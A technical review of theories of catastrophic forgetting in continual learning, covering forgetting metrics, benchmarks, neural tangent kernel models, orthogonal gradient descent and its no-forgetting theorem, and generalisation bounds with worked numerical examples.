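# Theories of catastrophic forgetting: kernel models, teacher-student models and quadratic approximations

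## What a theory of forgetting has to explain

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Neural networks are bad at it. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and then trains only on cows and horses, will often lose most of its ability to tell cats from dogs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is the rise in error (or the fall in accuracy) on an earlier task after training on later ones.

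The basic cause of forgetting is simple. A network computes a function $f(x;w)$ of an input $x$, where $w$ is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of error on the current data. All tasks share the same weights, and once the old data are gone, nothing in the loss keeps the weights near the values that suited the old task. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. But this explanation doesn't predict whether accuracy will fall by two percentage points or sixty. Since about 2020, theorists have tried to calculate the fall by replacing the network with something simpler.

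The size of the effect came as a surprise. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small weight changes made in learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, and then on the 17 that involve a two. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of human memory and tried several variants of the network, none of which prevented it.

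### Measuring forgetting

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on held-out test examples of task $j$ once the network has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define average accuracy and average forgetting after $k$ tasks as

$$A_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{k,j},\qquad F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k}\,a_{l,j}-a_{k,j}\Big).$$

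Average forgetting compares each old task's present accuracy with its best earlier accuracy. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses an older measure, backward transfer. It averages $a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}$, the change in accuracy on task $j$ since the network finished training on it, so large negative values mean forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example where the two measures disagree. Accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks, so forgetting is 0.3 by their measure but 0.2 by the older one, because training on the second task briefly improved accuracy on the first. With only two tasks, the measures differ only in sign. Both remain in use, and *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports both, with the sign of backward transfer flipped.

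Average accuracy alone can't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. A network with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Theorists often calculate drift, which is the change in the network's predictions on old inputs. Drift, loss and accuracy can move in different directions. Suppose a network classifies by the sign of its output, and the right label for some old example is $+1$. If later training moves the output from 2 to 0.3, the prediction has drifted by 1.7, but accuracy is unchanged because the sign is still right. The squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.49, because 0.3 is closer to 1 than 2 is. The logistic loss, which keeps shrinking as a correct output grows, has risen from 0.13 to 0.55. If the output had started at 0.1, a drift of only 0.2 could have turned a right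 answer into a wrong one.

If the network fitted the old training labels exactly, the squared drift on those examples equals the new squared error. Overparameterised networks, which have many more weights than training examples, often do fit exactly, which is a large part of drift's appeal. But the equality holds only on the training examples, and a theorem about them need not carry over to fresh test data. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) studies a method that stores the output gradients of earlier examples and removes the part of each update that lies along them. Its main no-forgetting result has the same limitation, because it shows only that predictions on those stored examples do not change.

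A fall in accuracy also does not show that the knowledge is gone. Early researchers knew of networks that failed every test on their old patterns but relearned them very quickly, though French adds that later work also found deeper losses. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of features, the patterns that a layer of the network encodes. It distinguishes two cases that none of the accuracy formulas separates. Training on new tasks may squeeze a feature until it overlaps with others, which no later layer can undo. Or the feature may survive intact while the layers that read it no longer match it, in which case realigning the readout restores performance.

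### Benchmarks, and one head or many

Most of the experiments that test the theories use one of three task sequences. Permuted MNIST takes a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits and, for each task, shuffles the pixels of every image in the same random order. The labels stay the same, but the inputs become unrelated across tasks. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a fixed angle per task, so two tasks can be nearly identical or very different depending on the angles chosen. Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small colour photographs into groups of classes, one group per task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks of five classes, while *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) used ten tasks of ten, so the amount of forgetting reported on Split CIFAR-100 depends on the split. The 2022 paper also notes that Permuted MNIST has fallen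 out of favour because it is too artificial.

Whether tasks share an output layer matters even more. With separate heads, each task has its own output layer, and the network receives the task's identity with each test example. With a shared head, a single output layer serves every task. If the digits arrive in pairs, 0 and 1 first and 8 and 9 last, a network with separate heads only has to choose between two digits. A shared head with one output per digit has to choose among ten, and so has to distinguish digits such as 1 and 2 that never appeared in the same task. A shared head can also reuse the same outputs for all tasks, as in Permuted MNIST, where every task has the labels 0 to 9.

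Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran Split CIFAR-100 in all of these ways. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's estimated importance to old tasks.

| Training | Separate heads | Shared head, 10 reused outputs | Shared head, 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one task after another | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
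| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All tasks at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC seems to prevent nearly all forgetting in the left column but to have no effect in the right one. The plain network's 7.7% is below the 10% it would score if it knew the last task perfectly and no other. On the digit version, which has five tasks, plain training with a shared head ended at 19.9%, almost exactly the 20% it would score by knowing one task perfectly. The left column is also less impressive than it looks, because ten small networks, one per task and with the same total number of weights, reached 76.8% and by construction forget nothing. In all these runs the convolutional layers, the lower part of the network that processes the image, were pre-trained and frozen, so any forgetting happened in the layers above.

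### The questions

A theory of forgetting should predict how much a network will forget, or at least bound it, from quantities that can be known in advance. It should also explain how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks, which is the most complicated factor because tasks can resemble each other in their inputs, in the features they need or in how they use those features. Finally, it should explain whether wider networks forget less, whether that benefit runs out, and whether forgetting keeps accumulating as the number of tasks grows or levels off.

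A theory of forgetting has to account for the effect of training length. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 Rotated MNIST tasks and found that backward transfer was $-0.08$ with one pass through each task's data, $-0.25$ with two and $-0.40$ with five. The network forgot less with one pass, but it had also learned less. Its average accuracy on each task right after learning it, calculated from final average accuracy and backward transfer, was about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with five. Final average accuracy still fell from 0.53 to 0.43, because the extra forgetting outweighed the extra learning. Under EWC, backward transfer instead improved with more passes, from $-0.19$ to $-0.11$.

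Finally, a theory should explain why remedies such as replay and weight penalties help, and predict when they will stop helping. EWC, for example, clearly stops helping when tasks share one output head instead of having separate ones.

### The network as a linear function of its weights

Three simplifications make such questions tractable. The most widely used one replaces the network by its first-order approximation around some starting weights $w_0$:

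$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)^{\top}(w-w_0).$$

The output is the starting output plus a weighted sum of the weight changes, with the gradients $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ as fixed coefficients. It is therefore linear in the weights, though still a complicated function of the image $x$. Stacking the gradients with one row per output and example gives the Jacobian, so the simplification amounts to holding the Jacobian constant.

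Inner products of these gradients define a similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)^{\top}\,\nabla_w f(x';w_0).$$

The kernel affects forgetting by scaling how much training on a new example changes old predictions. With half the squared error as the loss, one training step of size $\eta$ on a new example $x'$ with label $y'$ changes the output at an old input $x$ by $-\eta\,K(x,x')\,(f(x';w)-y')$. The old prediction doesn't change if the kernel $K(x,x')$ is zero or if the network already gets the new example right. The residual is the part of a new task's labels that the model does not yet predict when the task begins, and Bennani and colleagues use it as a proxy for how different the new task is.

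When is a constant Jacobian a fair description? Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, who introduced the kernel, proved that in a network of finite width it varies during training, but that with their scaling of the weights it becomes constant as the layers grow infinitely wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is not really the point. They call training lazy when the network and its linear approximation stay close until training stops, and for squared error they give a sufficient condition:

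$$\|f(w_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(w_0)\|}{\|Df(w_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $f(w_0)$ and $y$ collect outputs and labels, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Under this condition, training can remove the error before the Jacobian has had time to change much. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant brings this about, provided the output starts near zero. Conversely, very wide networks with a different scaling are not lazy at all.

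The lazy regime excludes feature learning, meaning training in which the hidden representation, and so the kernel, changes substantially. This can greatly reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. It reached 91.0% test accuracy when trained normally, while its linearised version reached 56.7%. Slow optimisation explains some of the gap, since the linearised network reached only 55.0% on its training images, and the paper cites a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Even so, a theory of forgetting in the lazy regime leaves out changes to the features, which are one obvious way to damage performance on an old task.

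Simplified models give clear answers. For example, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, in the kernel regime, the regularised algorithm it studies is ordinary training with a rescaled step size, so it does not reduce forgetting.

### The old loss as a quadratic

A different shortcut leaves the network alone and simplifies the loss on the old task. Near the weights $w_1^*$ where training on task 1 ended,

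$$L_1(w)\approx L_1(w_1^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_1^*)^{\top}H_1\,(w-w_1^*).$$

This is a Taylor expansion whose linear term vanishes if $w_1^*$ is a minimum. The Hessian $H_1$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which give its curvature in every direction. Moving the weights raises the loss much more along sharply curved directions than along nearly flat ones.

The approximation is unreliable for weights far from $w_1^*$, and training on a new task may well move them far. The full Hessian is also too big to use. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's fairly small CIFAR-100 network had 1,109,240 weights, so its Hessian would have about 1.2 trillion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal of a related matrix called the Fisher information, which gives one number per weight, and ignores all interactions between weights.

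### Labels from a known teacher

The remaining simplification concerns the data. In place of photographs and human labels, the theorist fixes a small network, the teacher, and lets it label random inputs. Another network, the student, trains to imitate it. For continual learning there is one teacher per task. In a common version with one hidden layer, teacher $t$ produces

$$y^{(t)}(x)=\sum_{m} v^{(t)}_m\,g\big(u^{(t)}_m\cdot x\big),$$

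where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, the $u$'s are the input-to-hidden weights and the $v$'s the hidden-to-output weights. The student has the same form with its own weights.

Since the right answer is known for every possible input, forgetting can be measured without a test set, as the growth in the expected gap between the student and its first teacher. Task similarity can also be controlled precisely. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, vary how far two teachers share their $u$'s (feature similarity) separately from how far they share their $v$'s (readout similarity), which cannot be done cleanly with photographs. The student's features can change during training, unlike those of a linearised network. However, the setup is less realistic, because random inputs have little of the structure of images and the teachers are tiny. Many of these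 models simplify further by dropping the nonlinearity $g$. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, does this to study inputs with a low-dimensional hidden structure.

If the network is linear in its weights and the loss is squared error, the loss on the old task is exactly quadratic, however far the weights move, and its Hessian is the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, up to a constant factor. Much of what holds for kernel models can therefore be restated in terms of curvature. But a quadratic approximation doesn't imply a kernel model, because a loss can be approximately quadratic around a minimum that the network reached by learning features.

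A theory can avoid all three. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) assumes no particular architecture and does not require a convex loss. It uses algorithmic stability, which is roughly how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. This approach is general, but it gives upper bounds, which can be correct and still be far above the forgetting that actually occurs.

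## Orthogonal gradient descent when the kernel stays fixed

If a network is linear in its weights, an update changes an old prediction only through the part of the update that lies along that prediction's gradient. Subtracting that part leaves the prediction alone. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, does exactly this. It works as follows:

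1. Train on the first task in the usual way.
2. For each old example worth protecting, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, at the point where training ended.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes each gradient in turn and subtracts whatever lies along the vectors already in the set.
4. On the new task, compute the loss gradient $g$ as usual, subtract its parts along the stored vectors, and take a step along what remains:

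$$\tilde g = g-\sum_i \frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\tilde g.$$

5. At the end of the task, add its own gradients to the set.

OGD stores gradients of the output rather than of the loss. This matters because once the network fits an old example well, the loss gradient there is close to zero and carries almost no information about which directions to avoid. A good fit does not make the output gradient vanish.

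Take a network with two weights and one old example, whose output gradient is $(1,0)$. A new example has output gradient $(3,4)$, and its output is too high by 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the loss gradient is also $(3,4)$. OGD subtracts the part along $(1,0)$, which is $(3,0)$, and keeps $(0,4)$. A step of size 0.01 changes the weights by $(0,-0.04)$, and the old output changes by $1\times 0+0\times(-0.04)=0$. A plain step would have changed the weights by $(-0.03,-0.04)$ and the old output by $-0.03$.

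The projected step still reduces the new loss as long as $\tilde g$ is not zero, because the inner product of $-\tilde g$ with $g$ is $-\|\tilde g\|^2$. But progress is slower, and the weights have to move further. If both methods train until they fit the new example, plain gradient descent moves the weights by $(-0.12,-0.16)$, a distance of 0.20, and OGD moves them by $(0,-0.25)$. A second old example with gradient $(1,1)$ would leave no direction in the plane perpendicular to both stored gradients, so $\tilde g$ would be zero and the network could learn nothing more. OGD therefore needs many more weights than stored gradients.

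### When the stored gradients go out of date

Suppose that by the time a later task begins, the old example's true gradient has turned by about six degrees, from $(1,0)$ to $(0.995,0.1)$. OGD still has $(1,0)$ in memory, so it makes the same weight update of $(0,-0.25)$, and the old output drifts by $-0.025$. Plain training would have caused a drift of $-0.135$. The stale gradient therefore still prevents most of the drift, but the protection is no longer exact, and the errors can add up over many tasks.

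Farajtabar and colleagues accept this as a limitation. OGD uses gradients from the end of the old task because the old data are no longer available to recompute them at the current weights. They argue that an overparameterised network has a good solution for both tasks close to the old task's solution, so the gradients need not change much on the way there. They also found that large learning rates made OGD worse, as expected if big steps move the weights out of the region where the old gradients are accurate.

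The tests used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a memory of 200 gradients. After five Permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy on the first task was 79.5% with OGD, 60.6% with plain training and 64.5% with EWC. A-GEM, which stores old examples and projects an update only if the update would raise the loss on them, reached 85.5%. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 93.2%.

The variant of OGD in these experiments protects only one output per example, the one for the correct class. This reduces memory use by a factor of ten, and it slightly outperformed the variants that protect all the outputs or their average. But even if the gradients never change, the network can still learn to misclassify old examples. If the correct class has an output of 5 and another class has 2, later training can raise the 2 to 6 without changing the protected output, and the network then chooses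 the wrong class.

The main practical drawback of OGD is the memory it needs. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives both the storage and the computation per update as the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. The MNIST network above has about 89,600 weights, so storing 200 gradients takes about 18 million numbers, compared with about 157,000 for the 200 images. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive for deep networks, and analyses OGD for linear regression, where an output's gradient is the input and so doesn't change during training.

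### Training as a chain of kernel regressions

Bennani and colleagues worked out what function a network computes after a whole sequence of tasks, assuming that the linear approximation holds. They use squared error and add a small penalty $\lambda$ on the distance from the weights where the previous task ended. Training on task $\tau$, with inputs $X_\tau$ and labels $y_\tau$, then means choosing the weight change $\Delta w$ that minimises

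$$\|\Phi_\tau^\top\Delta w-\tilde y_\tau\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta w\|^2,\qquad \tilde y_\tau=y_\tau-f_{\tau-1}(X_\tau).$$

The columns of $\Phi_\tau$ are the output gradients of the new examples, and $\tilde y_\tau$ is the residual. This is ridge regression, a standard problem with an exact solution:

$$\Delta w=\Phi_\tau(\Phi_\tau^\top\Phi_\tau+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde y_\tau.$$

Taking the inner product with the gradient at any input $x$ gives their Theorem 1:

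$$f_\tau(x)=f_{\tau-1}(x)+k_\tau(x,X_\tau)\,\big(k_\tau(X_\tau,X_\tau)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\tilde y_\tau .$$

For plain gradient descent, $k_\tau$ is the ordinary NTK. Under OGD the weights can move only in directions perpendicular to the stored gradients. Writing $\Delta w=Qz$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the permitted directions, and solving for $z$ gives the same formula with a different kernel:

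$$k_\tau(x,x')=\nabla f(x)^\top QQ^\top\nabla f(x').$$

OGD is kernel regression with the protected directions removed from every gradient. In the two-weight example, this reduces the kernel between the new example and itself from 25 to 16, and the kernel between the old and new examples from 3 to 0. The residual is $-1$, so with $\lambda=0$ plain training changes the old prediction by $\frac{3}{25}\times(-1)=-0.12$, while OGD leaves it unchanged.

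Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the final network is the starting network plus one correction per task, each fitted to the network's errors at that point. Drift on an old task is the sum of the later corrections, evaluated at that task's inputs.

### The no-forgetting theorem

The theorem follows almost immediately. For a training example $x$ from task $\tau$, the change in its prediction by the end of task $T$ is

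$$f_T(x)-f_\tau(x)=\sum_{k=\tau+1}^{T}\nabla f(x)\cdot(w_k-w_{k-1}).$$

If $\nabla f(x)$ is in the memory, every later weight change is perpendicular to it, so every term in the sum is zero. OGD then causes no forgetting on that example, no matter how many tasks follow or how different they are.

The result covers only training examples whose gradients are in memory. In the two-weight example, the model's output on a test input from the old task with gradient $(1,0.5)$ would still drift by $-0.125$ under OGD, compared with $-0.20$ under plain training. The theorem assumes unlimited memory because protecting a whole task requires storing the gradients of all its training examples.

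The guarantee also requires the kernel to stay fixed. An earlier version of the paper, for a 2020 workshop, recomputed the gradients at the start of each task, so they could differ between tasks. It proved only that OGD preserves the training predictions of the task immediately before, because gradients from older tasks might already be stale. The later version assumes a constant kernel, which extends the guarantee to every earlier task.

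### What the guarantee implies for new data

Bennani and colleagues also bound the expected loss on fresh examples from an old task. Leaving out a sampling term that doesn't depend on how the tasks relate, and writing $K_k$ for $k_k(X_k,X_k)$, the bound has the form

$$L_\tau(f_T)\le E_\tau+F_\tau+\sum_{k=1}^{T}O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\tilde y_k^\top(K_k+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde y_k}{n_k}}\right).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in task $k$, and $E_\tau$ is the training error on task $\tau$ just after learning it, which comes only from the penalty $\lambda$. $F_\tau$ is the forgetting term. It is zero for OGD, and for plain gradient descent it is

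$$F_\tau=\frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{k=\tau+1}^{T}\big\|k_k(X_\tau,X_k)(K_k+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde y_k\big\|^2 .$$

This is the mean squared drift that each later task causes on the old training inputs, summed over tasks. The derivation mistakenly bounds the square of a sum by the sum of the squares. If two later tasks each raise an old output by 1, the total drift is 2 and its square is 4, but the formula gives 2. Multiplying $E_\tau+F_\tau$ by $T-\tau+1$ corrects the bound for plain gradient descent. The OGD bound is unaffected because there is no later drift to add up.

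The remaining sum measures how complicated a function the network has had to learn. It comes from Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The sum grows with every task that the network doesn't already predict, so even the OGD bound gets looser as dissimilar tasks accumulate. The same residual also adds more to the sum under OGD. In the two-weight example, $\tilde y^\top K^{-1}\tilde y$ is $1/25$ for plain training and $1/16$ for OGD, because OGD has to fit the new label using only the part of the gradient that remains after projection. The bounds show that OGD removes one source of error but can increase another, so they don't prove that it always does better on fresh data.

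The same sum suggests that task order matters. Bennani and colleagues argue that alternating between two dissimilar tasks gives a larger bound than finishing all visits to one before starting the other, because every switch produces a large residual. This makes sense for plain training, where each switch undoes earlier learning, but it is less convincing for OGD. If the predictions on the first task's stored examples have not changed, returning to those examples leaves almost no residual, and only new examples of the task would add much to the sum.

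### Testing the explanation

Bennani and colleagues first tested the effect of width. They trained networks of different hidden sizes with OGD on long sequences of MNIST and CIFAR-100 tasks, then measured the change in training accuracy on the stored examples. Wider networks forgot less, as the theorem predicts if extra width keeps the kernel closer to constant. This is a good test of the theorem because it measures forgetting only on the examples the theorem covers.

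Their other test used OGD+, a variant that also saves some of the old examples. At the end of every task, it recomputes their gradients at the current weights and adds them to the memory. If stale gradients cause the forgetting, refreshing them should help. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points and final average accuracy in per cent. CUB200 is a set of photographs of 200 bird species, split into ten tasks.

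| | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per training example | 2 | 2 | 28 | 1,166 |
| Forgetting, OGD | 9.71 | 17.77 | 20.86 | 12.99 |
| Forgetting, OGD+ | 5.98 | 8.57 | 21.59 | 12.89 |
| Accuracy, plain training | 76.31 | 71.06 | 50.77 | 53.93 |
| Accuracy, OGD | 85.00 | 79.17 | 61.82 | 57.89 |
| Accuracy, OGD+ | 88.65 | 87.73 | 61.11 | 57.99 |

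On the two MNIST sequences, refreshing the gradients removed 38% and 52% of the forgetting, which is good evidence that stale gradients caused much of it. Refreshing made no real difference on Split CIFAR-100 and CUB200. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to the networks used there having many more weights per example, so the Jacobian changes less and the gradients need little refreshing.

If the Jacobian barely changes, the theorem predicts almost no forgetting on the stored examples, yet OGD still lost 21 points to forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 and 13 on CUB200. The CUB200 result is especially hard to explain because the network had over a thousand weights per example and its image-processing layers were pre-trained and frozen, which is about as favourable as conditions get in a practical experiment. Something other than between-task staleness must account for most of the remaining forgetting.

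Several things could explain the forgetting. The memory held only some of the gradients, and only for the correct class. Average forgetting is measured on test examples, which the theorem doesn't cover. The Jacobian might also change a lot within a single task. In that case OGD+ would not help much, because it refreshes the stored gradients only between tasks, and equal scores for OGD and OGD+ would not show that the kernel was constant.

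The experiments can't separate these explanations, though one result points towards changes within a task. In the paper's extended experiments, A-GEM beat both OGD and OGD+ on most benchmarks, although it protects far fewer directions. Bennani and colleagues think this is probably because A-GEM recomputes its gradient at every training step. But A-GEM also allows updates that improve old tasks, which could also explain its advantage. A better test would measure drift separately on stored training examples, unstored training examples and test examples, along with the change in the kernel.

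OGD+ also has to keep old data, and avoiding this was one of OGD's original attractions. Recomputing a gradient protects the network's current prediction, even if it has already drifted away from the right answer.

Stable SGD, which is ordinary gradient descent with settings chosen to limit forgetting, also did well in the comparison. It beat OGD+ on Rotated MNIST (88.92%) and Split CIFAR-100 (72.86%) but did worse on Permuted MNIST.

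### How much memory is enough?

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) covers limited memory within the same framework. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) argue more broadly that no method can, in general, avoid forgetting without remembering everything that matters about the past.

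Their definitions are very broad and allow any pass-or-fail criterion, such as a training error below 5%. Weights are acceptable for a task if they meet the criterion on that task. A continual learner carries forward its current weights and some stored information. It is optimal if, for every sequence of tasks from some permitted collection, its weights after each task are acceptable for all the tasks so far.

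Two settings of the weights are equivalent if they are acceptable for exactly the same permitted tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent weights that is still acceptable. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner has perfect memory if the collection of tasks is rich enough, because future tasks might then rule out every acceptable solution except one. A learner that could not reconstruct that solution would fail even though it existed.

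In a linear model, OGD has perfect memory in this sense, because the current weights and the span of the stored gradients describe every solution that still fits all the old examples exactly. These solutions are the current weights plus any movement perpendicular to the stored gradients, so they form a flat set, which is a vertical line in the two-weight example. A model with $p$ weights needs to store at most $p$ perpendicular vectors, though that is $p^2$ numbers, which is a lot for a large network. Once all $p$ are stored, the model can't learn anything new. For a nonlinear network, no comparably short description of the surviving solutions is available, and the old gradients only approximate them near the current weights.

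The result on computing time is weaker. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that finding weights acceptable for all tasks is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. They say this decision is NP-hard if the acceptable sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides), which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their example is a linear model that has to predict every label to within a fixed tolerance. Each such condition is a linear inequality, and finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, which computers solve in polynomial time, so the example doesn't support the claim. The definition also has a problem, because two disjoint polytopes have no common solution, so no learner can be optimal on a collection that contains both. Hardness remains plausible for the much more complicated sets that neural networks produce.

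Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that replay, which approximates perfect memory by keeping old examples, should be more reliable than penalties on weight changes. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's Split CIFAR-100 results only partly fit this conclusion, since replay beat EWC only when tasks shared a head. We can't tell from a theorem about every possible sequence of tasks which methods suffice for the sequences people actually use.

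### Forgetting while training is still under way

The results so far describe the network after training has converged. In practice training often stops earlier, and the kernel model can handle this with little extra work. In the same setting, with $\lambda=0$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the unfitted part of the new labels by $I-\eta K$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the new examples. After $t$ steps the drift at an old input $x$ is

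$$k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-(I-\eta K)^t\big)\,\tilde y .$$

In the two-weight example, the factor is $1-0.01\times25=0.75$. After one step, plain training has fitted 25% of the new residual and caused 25% of the eventual drift, which is the $-0.03$ calculated earlier. After ten steps, both figures are 94%. With many new examples, training fits the directions where $K$ is large much sooner than those where it is small. Stopping early can then avoid some drift with little loss of learning, if the interference lies mostly in the directions that training fits slowly.

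Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning*, analyse the continuous-time version, kernel gradient flow, within the NTK regime. They bound the error on fresh data at intermediate stages of training. They need both upper and lower bounds because forgetting is the difference between two errors. For example, if the error on an old task is now at most 0.30, forgetting could still be close to 0.30, since the error might have started near zero. If the error is known to have started at 0.10 or more, forgetting is at most 0.20.

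Two quantities control forgetting in this analysis: the cross-task kernel, which is the kernel between old and new inputs, and the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the steepest rate at which the loss can change. With a smaller constant, the same change in predictions raises the error less.

To reduce the cross-task kernel, Zheng and colleagues project updates away from the gradients of all earlier samples, computed at the most recent task's model. They call this OGD+, but it differs from Bennani and colleagues' OGD+, which recomputes gradients for only a sample of old examples and also keeps the stale gradients. Zheng and colleagues' full method, Orthogonal Penalized Gradient Descent, adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to make the loss less steep. They report that experiments on several benchmarks agree with the theory and that the full method works well.

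*Learning curves for continual learning in neural networks* studies the same regime with statistical mechanics, which gives typical errors instead of bounds.

### A network where the bound has explicit terms

To evaluate a bound stated in terms of kernels, we need to know how large those kernels are for actual data. In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar choose a data set simple enough to work this out. Each task has four clusters of points in $d$ dimensions. Examples labelled $+1$ lie around $\mu_+$ and $-\mu_+$, and examples labelled $-1$ lie around $\mu_-$ and $-\mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are perpendicular. No linear classifier can separate the labels. Cluster centres from different tasks are also perpendicular, and the noise along any one direction is small compared with the distance from the origin to a centre.

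The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units with activation $z^2/2$. Only the hidden weights train. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf)$, and training stops early enough for the outputs to stay on the sloping part of it, where every example pushes with constant force. With $K$ tasks, $n$ examples per task and $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on each, the rise in training loss on task $k$ by the end is at most of order

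$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{d\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\right)+\frac{(\eta TK)^2}{\sqrt m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ means a power of $\log d$.

The formula is easier to understand through the kernel. For this activation the NTK of a wide network is close to $(x\cdot x')^2$, so later training changes an old output $f(x)$ by about $\eta T$ times the sum, over new tasks, of each task's average $y'(x\cdot x')^2$. New examples labelled $+1$ raise the output and those labelled $-1$ lower it, and these effects nearly cancel because the tasks are perpendicular. A finite sample leaves a mismatch that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The term without $n$ or $m$ is a smaller mismatch that remains however large $n$ is, because the noise in each old example points slightly more towards one of the new centres than the other. The term in $1/\sqrt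 m$ is the error in treating the network as linear, and it disappears only as the network becomes very wide.

This implies that more data for later tasks should reduce forgetting of earlier ones, even when the tasks have nothing in common, provided the number of training steps stays the same. In practice, a larger data set often means more steps, which would raise $\eta T$ and could cancel the benefit.

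To get from training loss to test loss, Taheri and colleagues add a bound on the gap between the two for task $k$ after all the later tasks. The gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\,e^{\,\eta T(K-k+1)/\sqrt m}.$$

It is small if the old task had many examples and the network is wide enough to keep the exponent small. Together, the bounds show that plain gradient descent, with no replay or penalty, can learn all the tasks with vanishing forgetting if $n$ is about $d^2K$, $T$ is about $d^2$ and $m$ is about $d^8K^4$.

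For $d=100$ and three tasks, the required width of $d^8K^4$ is about $8\times10^{17}$ hidden units, before any constant factors. Even then, the bound on forgetting falls only as an inverse power of $\log d$. The result shows that a regime without forgetting exists, but it would be a poor guide to how wide a real network should be.

The experiments use far smaller networks and show the same trends. On three of these cluster tasks, raising the sample from 2,500 to 5,000 examples per task could remove the forgetting almost entirely. The network also forgot less of the first task when only the later tasks' samples grew. The effect also appeared with other activations and losses, and on pairs of MNIST digits, where the network learned to tell 0 from 1 using 50 examples and then 2 from 3 using samples of different sizes.

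In a sequence of six tasks, doubling the steps from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered the loss on the first task right after learning it, but the loss then rose more and was eventually higher overall. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw the same trade-off on Rotated MNIST.

Widening the network from 100 towards 1,000 hidden units reduced forgetting, but widening it from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. The bound also levels off as the width $m$ grows, because only its last term depends on $m$.

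## Forgetting as overlap between tasks' gradients

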